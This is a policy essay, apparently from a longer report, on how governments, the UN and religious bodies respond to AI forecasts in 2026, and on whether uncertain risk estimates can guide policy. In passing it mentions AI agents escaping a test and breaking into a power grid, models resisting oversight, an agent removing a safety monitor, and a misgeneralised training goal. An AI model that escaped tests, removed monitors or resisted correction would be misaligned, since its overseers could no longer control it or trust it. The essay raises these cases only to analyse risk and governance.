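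In October Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that technology becomes a threat only in the wrong hands and that military AI needs no new preventive limits, according to the regional newspaper Podmoskovye Segodnya, citing the TASS news agency. His view directly contradicts forecasts of loss of control, in which an AI does harm that nobody intended.

| State | Position on the danger | What its speakers put first |
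|---|---|---|
| UK | Accepts the companies' warning | Testing, transparency, resilience |
| France | Accepts it | Common rules and oversight within the UN |
| Pakistan | Accepts it | Human control, with a say for all countries |
| China | Wants human control; objects to "threat narratives" | Development, access, the UN as main channel |
| Russia | Admits some risks; rejects a focus on them | National control, specialised forums, fair access |
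| US | Trump calls it a hoax | Keeping the lead; no global governance |

The US, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the American position alone was enough to rule out binding limits. The meeting ended without an agreement.

### Talks between the US and China

President Xi visited the White House the next day. Before the visit, officials from both countries had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After the summit, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

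Such a channel could be useful to people who disagree about the long-range forecasts. Suppose an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials might take this for a US attack, and a quick message could stop them from retaliating. This would work only if the company promptly discovered the break-in and told its government, but Australia's government did not learn of the June intrusion until September.

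Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither government included this in its written statements.

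In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already reached a narrower but firmer agreement. They affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Bessent's version would cover far more, from choosing targets to moving supplies. But "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to glancing at a screen, and without a written text neither side can hold the other to a particular meaning.

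### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and said it was damaging start-ups. Sacks repeated the charge in late 2026, after Amodei published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

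The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Safety rules often have fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. A hypothetical compliance cost of $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of the revenue of a company bringing in $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in September, but all the revenue of a start-up bringing in $100 million. Licensing, which Bengio asked for, is a particularly common way for established firms to keep out competitors. Companies that help write the tests can also favour methods they already use.

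Supporters of regulation can reply that lawmakers can exempt small developers, since training the most capable models takes a lot of money and computing power. The wait in Amodei's plan would also hurt the leading companies most. And many of the people giving the warning have no company to protect. Bengio works at a university, Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon gave up a job. Miliband cited the companies' self-interest as an argument for regulation, telling the Council that governments can't "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people.

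Sacks's charge is a good reason to check who would benefit from each rule. But it is weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### Falling behind a rival

Trump told the General Assembly that the US leads China in AI "by a lot" and would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The worry behind this is that a country that slows down alone loses its lead. If American companies were six months ahead (an invented figure) and paused for 90 days, a rival that kept going would close half the gap, and a second pause that year would close the rest.

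Whether racing makes sense depends on the forecasts. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of leading by Δ*w* and the chance that everyone loses control of AI by Δ*c*. Racing is worthwhile if

Δ*w* × *W* > Δ*c* × *C*

where *W* is how much better it is to lead than to trail, and *C* is how bad it would be to lose control. Say that racing raises the chance of leading by 30 percentage points, and that losing control would be ten times as bad as trailing a rival. Racing then makes sense only if it adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk of losing control. Someone who considers that risk a hoax will race, and someone who accepts Christiano's or Hinton's numbers probably won't. All the figures in this example are invented, but it shows why a government can't settle the question of racing without taking some view of the long-range risk.

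The usual reply is that both countries could slow down together. Each would have to verify what the other is doing, which is why Amodei asked the Council for verification systems. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reliably detect a secret training run, and detection will get harder as algorithms need less computing power every year. An agreement would also have to overcome Chinese suspicion of American motives. The objection about rivals is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, but much weaker against testing, incident reporting and other measures that take little time.

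Safety measures can also weaken a country's defences. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. That supports giving trusted defenders easier access, but one case doesn't show that the restrictions do more harm than good.

### Being shut out

Officials from poorer countries mostly worried about who would benefit from AI and who would write the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries can't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that the number of delegations raising AI in the General Assembly's debate rose from five to 128 in four years. The increase shows growing attention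 to AI, but it doesn't show that governments believe the long-range forecasts, since many speakers discussed fairness and accountability.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, accepted more directly than most ministers that people should limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. But in Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he also warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back. The June directive illustrates the concern of countries that fear being held back, because it showed that a decision in Washington can cut off foreign users.

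Estimates of how much poorer countries could lose from a slowdown differ enormously. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they act quickly on electricity, internet access and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years. Even a short delay could lead to many deaths if the World Bank is right, but if the IMF's estimate is closer, electricity and schools probably matter much more than when the next AI model is released.

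People who want limits reply that a pause in building stronger models would leave existing ones available, and that poorer countries would also suffer from an AI disaster, often with weaker defences. Guterres compares AI to climate change and wants developing countries to have an equal voice on both. An equal voice answers the complaint about rule-making better than the complaint about access, because a seat at the UN doesn't give a country chips.

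China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which offers these countries an alternative, and Pakistan joined as a founding member. At a Security Council debate on 24 November, Fu again opposed "technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China's support for open access is partly commercial, because it would also gain if more countries used its models.

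Russia took up the same grievance in a General Assembly resolution that opposes the monopolisation of AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that the Assembly's Second Committee passed it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says Western states objected most to the terms on sharing technology. In 2024 the Assembly adopted both an American and a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote, so agreement has become harder even on non-binding texts.

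### What was in writing by December 2026

| Date | Text or act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Acknowledges the risk; imposes no duties |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Creates both bodies; imposes no duties on companies |
| June 2026 | US directive on two Anthropic models | Suspended foreign access |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Provides for talks and notification, not limits on AI |
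| November 2026 | Russia's resolution | Passed in committee; not binding |
| November 2026 | Decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Starts two years of drafting |

Governments have come closest to international rules on military AI, though the decision to draft them leaves open whether they will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the decision took 13 years of discussion and that both the US and Russia resisted binding rules. Repkin praised the group's September report for its working definition of an autonomous weapon and its measures for human control. Those measures cover weapons that people choose to deploy, so they would do little about an agent that escapes from a company's test. Pakistan's ambassador called for a further limit, telling the Council in November that nobody should ever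 use AI to target the systems that control nuclear weapons, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026).

National and regional laws set the binding rules for AI companies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Neither law limits how capable AI may become, and both apply regardless of when AGI arrives, so lawmakers did not have to agree on a date.

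The red-lines campaign had asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but in early December governments had no such text to sign. The General Assembly was due to vote that month on Russia's resolution, which is mainly about access to AI.

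## How do religious bodies judge the forecasts?

Most religious bodies that have written about AI accept that it could do grave harm, but they don't adopt any forecaster's date or probability. The Catholic Church has written more than most. Its central government, the Holy See, has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and can speak, but not vote, in the UN General Assembly. Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and other Christian bodies have mostly written about how people use AI now, although some American evangelicals have addressed superhuman machines directly.

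### Three Catholic texts

Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, published *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. The Vienna ethicist Filipović notes, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, that the document drew together several years of Vatican statements on AI. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* followed in March 2026. In May, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching.

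The three documents don't carry equal weight. Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* explains that the commission only advises the doctrine department. Its members did approve the text unanimously, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads that department, authorised its publication with Leo's approval. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* contrasts *Antiqua et Nova*, which two departments issued, with the encyclical, which has the full authority of Catholic social teaching. The commission's text makes the most specific claim about timing, that AGI is "still far off", but it has the least authority of the three, so Catholics have the least reason to treat that claim as settled teaching.

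### Machines that cannot think

The two dicasteries distinguish two meanings of "intelligence". In AI research, the word usually means producing a suitable output, however the machine does so. In Catholic thought, intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes moral judgement, relationships with others, bodily experience and openness to truth. By that standard, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote applies the same view to AGI, which would remain "functional in nature" even if it appeared truly intelligent.

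This claim is about what AI is and sets no clear limit on what AI can do, so no benchmark score could disprove it. Even if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the dicasteries could count the proof as a very impressive functional achievement.

Forecasts of catastrophe assume only that AI has the functional kind of intelligence. Researchers who warn that a misaligned AI might resist correction are making a claim about its behaviour. An agent can remove a safety monitor whether or not it understands what it is doing. So the Church can consistently deny that machines think and still worry about what they might do.

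The dicasteries hold that only a person can follow a conscience or take moral responsibility. If anything, this view adds to the worry about advanced AI. If it is right, nobody can count on a very capable machine to recognize for itself that an instruction is wrong, although developers might still train it to behave as if it could.

Some philosophers would reject the distinction because they think a mind is whatever performs the functions of a mind. On their view, a machine that did everything a thinking person does would be thinking. The dicasteries call this view functionalist and argue that it leads people to value one another for the work they can do. The dispute matters a lot to whether a machine could ever deserve moral concern, but much less to whether it could be dangerous.

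The dicasteries are less convincing on how AI gets its goals. They write that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". An AI that learned to run right when its developers wanted it to collect a coin is a counterexample. The dicasteries add that people's control may diminish as AI gets better at learning independently, and they ask how to make sure that it serves people. But they don't consider whether training could produce a different goal from the one the developers chose. The International Theological Commission comes closer when it writes that development objectives "are managed independently by the system", but it doesn't explain how.

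### Catastrophe and AGI

The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* discusses "existential risk" in its section on war. It argues that machines that kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It notes that some AI researchers fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and says this danger "demands serious attention".

*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, ranks the risk of AI escaping human control below the "more immediate and pressing concern" that people with bad intentions will misuse it. The note cites history's atrocities as evidence of what people do with new power. That ranking was reasonable at the time, when the evidence of models resisting oversight came almost entirely from laboratories. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened that evidence, but the danger from people who mean harm is still better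 documented.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built for medical research could be as dangerous as one built by an army. Someone who read only *Antiqua et Nova*, however, could conclude that keeping AI out of weapons would remove most of the existential risk.

The dicasteries also recommend responding to AI as its social effects "become clearer", with families, companies and governments each acting at their own level. This works for harms that people can observe and then correct, such as deskilled jobs or biased medical tools, but it would come too late for an irreversible loss of control. The dicasteries partly address this case by asking for a clear stand against any application that inherently threatens human life. But someone must judge in advance which applications do, and the dicasteries offer no technical test.

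The International Theological Commission discusses AGI more directly, warning that it could have profound consequences that "risk escaping human control" if people deliberately weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence. It also describes a possible vicious circle in which people ask AI to manage the problems that AI has caused, until the process becomes irreversible. This scenario is close to gradual disempowerment. The commission says that "some" consider such a process almost inevitable, but it doesn't endorse that view.

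The commission says AGI is "still far off" but gives no argument, and in the next sentence it sets the question aside by calling AGI either "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". Its members approved the text in 2025, before AI's mathematical results of 2026. What they wrote is compatible with AGI being five years away or fifty, so a government could not use it to plan.

News reports can make the commission sound more certain of disaster than it was. One on stpatrick.cc quotes its statement that humanity faces questions so radical that they "threaten its existence as we have known it". Those words probably refer to a change in what human life is like more than to extinction, since the document is about human identity. *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God* (Mares, 2026) describes a religious danger in a "world ruled by machines", that people will put their trust in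 a "virtual God".

### Autonomous weapons

The Church's position on autonomous weapons is much firmer than its position on AGI. Pope Francis asked for a ban on the use of weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

One argument against autonomous weapons is about their consequences. They make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort, and they could set off an arms race beyond human oversight. This argument depends on predictions, and someone could answer that precise weapons might kill fewer civilians.

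The other reason is that a machine lacks the human capacity for moral judgement. Better technology wouldn't remove this objection, even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The objection doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI, which is probably why the Church can be so definite.

At the launch of the encyclical on 25 May, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he reached this view after conversations with industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. He relied on the people he consulted for the technical claim but drew the moral conclusion himself.

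### Would the predicted future be good?

Forecasters usually estimate how likely an outcome is, while religious bodies also consider whether people should want it. The Catholic Church and many economists disagree about which outcomes for work are desirable.

The two dicasteries accept that AI could raise productivity, create jobs and free workers for more creative tasks. But they warn that it often forces people to keep up with machines, and that human labour could lose its economic value as AI becomes more powerful. Quoting Francis, they say it "would be detrimental to humanity" if technological progress increasingly replaced human work.

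On the Catholic view, people would lose something under full automation even if total wages rose and governments shared out the gains, because work lets them develop, form relationships and contribute to a common life. In some economic models of full automation, total wages do rise even though labour's share of income collapses, and an economist might call that a success if the gains were shared.

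The claim that the end of work would harm people is consistent with the Church's insistence that a person's worth doesn't depend on economic output, since work, like friendship, can be good for people without being the source of their worth. The dicasteries' case is more vulnerable to the objection that people could find the same benefits in raising children, studying or volunteering. It is strongest if most people would not replace paid work with such activities, but nobody has good evidence on how a whole society would behave.

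Pope Leo tied his encyclical to the same subject by signing it 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on workers and industry. He writes that people shouldn't regard technology "in itself, as a force antagonistic to humanity". According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, warning that it could become a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. This could happen even with AI no more capable than today's.

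The Church's response to forecasts of longer lives is also mixed. The dicasteries welcome AI that improves diagnosis or brings treatment to people who lack it, so they would presumably welcome most of the cures that Amodei predicts. But the International Theological Commission criticises transhumanism, the movement to overcome ageing and even death through technology, and calls its search for immortality naive and arrogant. A lifespan of 150 years would go beyond curing disease but fall short of immortality.

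### The Holy See's diplomacy in 2026

In June, a Holy See diplomat speaking at the UN called for a "rigorous assessment" of AI's opportunities and risks, Catholic Culture reported. The diplomat was asking for evidence rather than judging the forecasts. The UN's scientific panel published its first report shortly afterwards.

In July, Leo sent the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva a message signed by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state. According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026), the message described the encyclical as the product of listening to people who work with AI. In August, Leo called human dignity and AI "one of the defining questions of our age" when he spoke to a network of Catholic legislators (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

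The language became stronger in September. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail quotes Parolin telling an audience in Rome that "the future of humanity is really at stake here", and that countries can't "go it alone". He was arguing for common international rules. The quotation doesn't make clear whether he meant human survival or the kind of society people will live in.

On 24 September, the day after AI executives briefed the Security Council, Pope Leo told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that AI can benefit humanity but has introduced "new dangers to security and international peace". He urged leaders to "govern wisely".

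The next day he spoke for about half an hour in Paris at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Boursorama's *A l'Unesco, le pape appelle à la protection des jeunes* (2026) reports that he objected to naming machines after the human ability to think. He said AI can correlate data but can't answer questions about the meaning of life, and he asked governments to protect children from exploitation. Aleteia's *À l’Unesco, Léon XIV défend la dignité de la vie humaine* (2026) adds that he defended international cooperation and warned of a "temptation of Babel" when people treat science as a means to power. Euronews' *Pope* (2026) reports his warning that AI must not become "an instrument of domination and injustice". In the reported parts of the speech, he discusses what people do with AI and does not predict that it will escape control.

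According to Reuters, the Vatican warned of an AI "apocalypse" years before the companies did, but the examples in its report are narrower. In 2019, Pope Francis warned that misinformation spread by AI could start a world war, and Vatican diplomats have argued against autonomous weapons for much longer. Both warnings are about how people might use machines, so the Church can fairly claim to have worried early, but not to have predicted a takeover by AI.

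Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, compared the Church's warnings about AI with its long campaign for nuclear disarmament. He told Reuters that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, while AI-generated content could destroy people's ability "to stay together as a society". Inspectors can count warheads in a storage site, but AI, he said, "is not this visible". This lack of visibility is also the main practical obstacle to a treaty limiting AI development.

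### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Benanti, an adviser to the Holy See, signed the statement, but his signature doesn't commit the Holy See to it.

The Vatican shares some of the campaigners' conclusions, such as the need for international rules and human control of weapons. But someone can accept those conclusions without believing that superintelligence is close or that a machine would resist being switched off. *Antiqua et Nova* treats AGI as hypothetical and does not call for a ban on superintelligence.

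### The Rome Call

In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican initiative that other religions have since joined. The signatories asked for AI that isn't developed solely to make a profit or gradually replace workers.

Muslim and Jewish leaders added their support at the Vatican in January 2023. They included representatives of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah leads, and of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Anglican Communion in 2024. That July, leaders of Buddhist, Hindu and other communities signed in Hiroshima, a city chosen as a reminder of the harm a powerful technology can do.

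The Rome Call's principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A hospital or a bank could apply all of them to software it already uses, and someone who expected AI to stop improving could still sign. The breadth of support therefore shows that many traditions agree on how to treat present AI, but it is almost no evidence of whether they believe forecasts of AGI.

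### Evangelical statements

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the US, has said more about the long-range future. Its public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but wrote that they did not fear the future because they believed nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of God's image.

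This belief comes close to ruling out one forecast, that machines will permanently replace humanity. The reason is theological, so no evidence about AI could support or weaken it for someone who doesn't share the faith. The belief is also compatible with enormous harm, since Christians have held it through plagues and world wars. The Catholic texts are less reassuring. The two dicasteries write of keeping humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction".

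In 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution urging Christians to help shape AI before it affects their churches and communities, and asking government and industry to develop it with great care. The resolution set no limits on how capable AI should become.

Two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, did ask for such a limit in a 2025 letter to President Trump. They supported powerful AI tools for curing disease and solving practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their distinction depends on Hinton's and Bengio's arguments about loss of control. They wrote for themselves, so the letter doesn't show what most evangelicals believe.

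The World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, issued a statement in 2023 on the "unregulated development" of AI and asked governments to act quickly. Governments could do so without accepting any particular forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

### Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist bodies

Muslim scholars have mostly discussed AI as a source of religious advice. Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian organisation with tens of millions of followers, ruled in 2023 that Muslims should not rely on AI's answers to religious questions as a guide to practice. In 2025 Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, held a conference in Cairo on training muftis for the age of AI. The ruling and the conference both concern the accuracy and authority of systems that believers can already use on their phones.

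In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism's Rabbinical Assembly approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. Nevins considered who is responsible for what such machines do and whether they could carry out religious duties. The second question is about future machines much more like people than those of 2019, but it concerns their status in Jewish law rather than the odds of a disaster.

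Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement that began in Japan, has joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign and argued at the UN for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Like the Vatican, it objects to letting a machine decide to kill, and that objection would apply even if AI did not improve further.

Religious authorities probably focus on the present partly because their job is to guide believers' current decisions, such as whether to trust a chatbot's ruling. Nobody needs a ruling on AGI in 2050 to decide how to act today, so silence about long-range forecasts is only weak evidence that these bodies reject them. Islam, Judaism and Buddhism also have no single authority comparable to the pope, so none of these statements represents the views of a whole religion.

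### Doubts about technical authority

Religious leaders have no special knowledge of how AI works, and some of their technical claims are weak. The International Theological Commission writes that AGI will depend on "the future development of quantum processors", but the main forecasting methods (Cotra's model, METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's simulations) all concern AI that runs on ordinary chips. A reader who believed the commission might watch for progress in quantum computing and miss the warning signs forecasters consider important.

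The Church answers that it contributes something else, which Pope Leo describes as "a wisdom concerning the human" (*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, US Conference of Catholic Bishops, 2026). Most of the moral reasoning in the Catholic texts still holds despite their technical mistakes. For example, the argument that a machine should never decide to kill doesn't depend on what kind of chip the machine uses.

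That defence applies to a religious body's judgements about what is good, but not to its estimates of how close AGI is. A statement that AGI is "still far off" deserves no extra weight for coming from theologians, and a papal warning about uncontrollable weapons is only as credible as the experts behind it.

### Closeness to companies and campaigners

For nearly a decade, Vatican officials have met Silicon Valley executives in a series of talks called the Minerva Dialogues. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. Leo thanked him there and accepted an "invitation to walk together", according to the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). In September the US bishops set up an AI taskforce on the same day that several of them met industry executives.

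Critics can reasonably worry that companies gain moral credit from such events without changing what they build. Companies can easily do this with the Rome Call, because it is voluntary and has no penalties for signatories who ignore it. The bishops might also adopt their hosts' view of the subject.

Benanti told Reuters that the Church is decentralised and that local bishops lead some of these conversations. Leo has said that listening to people with different views is a sign of hope. The Church's publications since the meetings began are a better defence of its independence. *Antiqua et Nova* criticises the concentration of power in a few wealthy companies, and the encyclical calls for global rules that would bind them. But Amodei and Altman have also asked for regulation, so calling for rules doesn't by itself prove independence. Support for a particular rule that Anthropic or Microsoft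 opposed would be stronger evidence.

Closeness to campaigners is also a concern, because when a Vatican adviser such as Benanti signs a campaign's statement, people could mistake a contested forecast for Church teaching. The Vatican could reduce this risk by also consulting researchers who expect slower change, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, and by stating publicly which claims it accepts.

Readers can also easily count the same warning twice. Pope Leo's alarm about autonomous weapons came partly from industry leaders, and the evangelical letter repeats a fear that AI researchers voiced first. A pope, a pastor and a company head who all say AI is dangerous may be relying on the same few experts.

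## Can forecasts this uncertain guide policy?

Governments must decide whether to act on AI before anyone can know which forecasts are right. A rough forecast can still help if it is precise enough for the decision at hand. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, think forecasts of the most serious risk, human extinction, don't meet this standard. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause it.

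### The case against the probabilities

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of many similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in judging whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

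A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would ruin farming worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Models such as Cotra's estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs but leave out loss of control.

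Forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the questions covered the full range of probabilities, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

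This objection overstates the difficulty, because a tester can choose the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers could therefore catch someone who habitually exaggerates small risks. They still couldn't show that skill at forecasting floods or coups carries over to superintelligence, so the objection seems partly right.

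Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a number that nobody can explain is a poor reason to stop a company from publishing a model. They have no such objection to forecasts of nearer, more measurable things, such as benchmark scores and economic effects.

### Refusing to estimate

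A government that won't estimate the risk still has to choose a policy, and its choice can imply an estimate. Suppose a measure would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion (all invented figures). Rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is below

$1 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.02%

Other people can challenge a stated probability more easily than an official's private hunch. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let people track who has forecast AI progress well. A commenter on the original essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

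These replies are weaker against the argument about legitimacy. Whatever the risk, a government might reject a ban because it couldn't justify one to the public. But that reason applies mainly to bans and licences, and hardly at all to public spending on research or defences.

Officials could also ask for more than one number. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which CSET calls the Belief. It is at most four in six, which CSET calls the Plausibility, because only two sides are known to be blank. The two numbers differ because we don't know what is on the hidden sides. To get similar numbers for AI, officials would ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence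 is that it won't.

The lower and upper estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe would probably be very far apart. This doesn't matter if the same decision makes sense at both ends of the range. A risk researcher whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in a newsletter therefore suggests first working out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision.

### What slowing AI would achieve

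LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. If these are the only two cases, and rapid progress has probability *q*, the total risk is

total = *q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

The total risk is 4% if rapid progress has a 25% chance, and 8% if it has a 75% chance. Two governments that accept LEAP's figures could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of two, just because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

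Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by eight percentage points, the difference between the cases. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why with an invented law about clothing. Traders think sales of Crocs shoes are 10% likely to reach a certain level if the president passes the law and 5% likely otherwise. That gap could exist even if the law does nothing for sales, because the president might pass it only if the shoes are already selling well.

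The same could be true of AI. Suppose the risk depends only on tension between countries, and is 11% in a tense world and 1% in a calm one. Suppose also that 90% of the worlds with rapid progress are tense, because rivals are racing, compared with 10% of the worlds with slow progress. Then

risk if rapid = 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

risk if slow = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These match LEAP's figures exactly, yet in this example slowing AI down would save nobody unless it also made the world calmer.

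The speed of AI progress probably does affect the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the institute says its scenarios only "partially identify" the added risk. The scenarios also describe progress only up to 2030, so a world classed as slow could still get highly capable AI in the 2040s.

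Forecasts are also hard to use because they usually include a guess about how people will respond. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone is sure a mission will deflect it. The chance of disaster is then close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea. People can easily ask what would happen if nobody acted against an asteroid, but the same question is much less clear for AI, because companies make their models more controllable anyway as part of making them useful.

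Forecasters can ask about countermeasures directly, as MIT and Queensland researchers did in their Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The answers are closer to what a government needs, but they don't show the effect of any single measure.

### RAND's review

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their review for RAND that methods for forecasting AGI are still immature. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI itself, because it hasn't arrived. Only a few teams build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them or find their errors.

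Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to human experts, and after that the test could hardly distinguish the leading models. Some benchmarks are also not fully independent of the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day the company announced a new model's score.

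The review rates trends in computing power and investment, along with the general shift towards earlier forecasts, as the most robust signals. It rates specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as the least robust. These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

Sarma and colleagues mainly advise treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. This approach is sensible, but no government can prepare for every plausible disaster, so planners still have to judge roughly how likely each scenario is when choosing between them.

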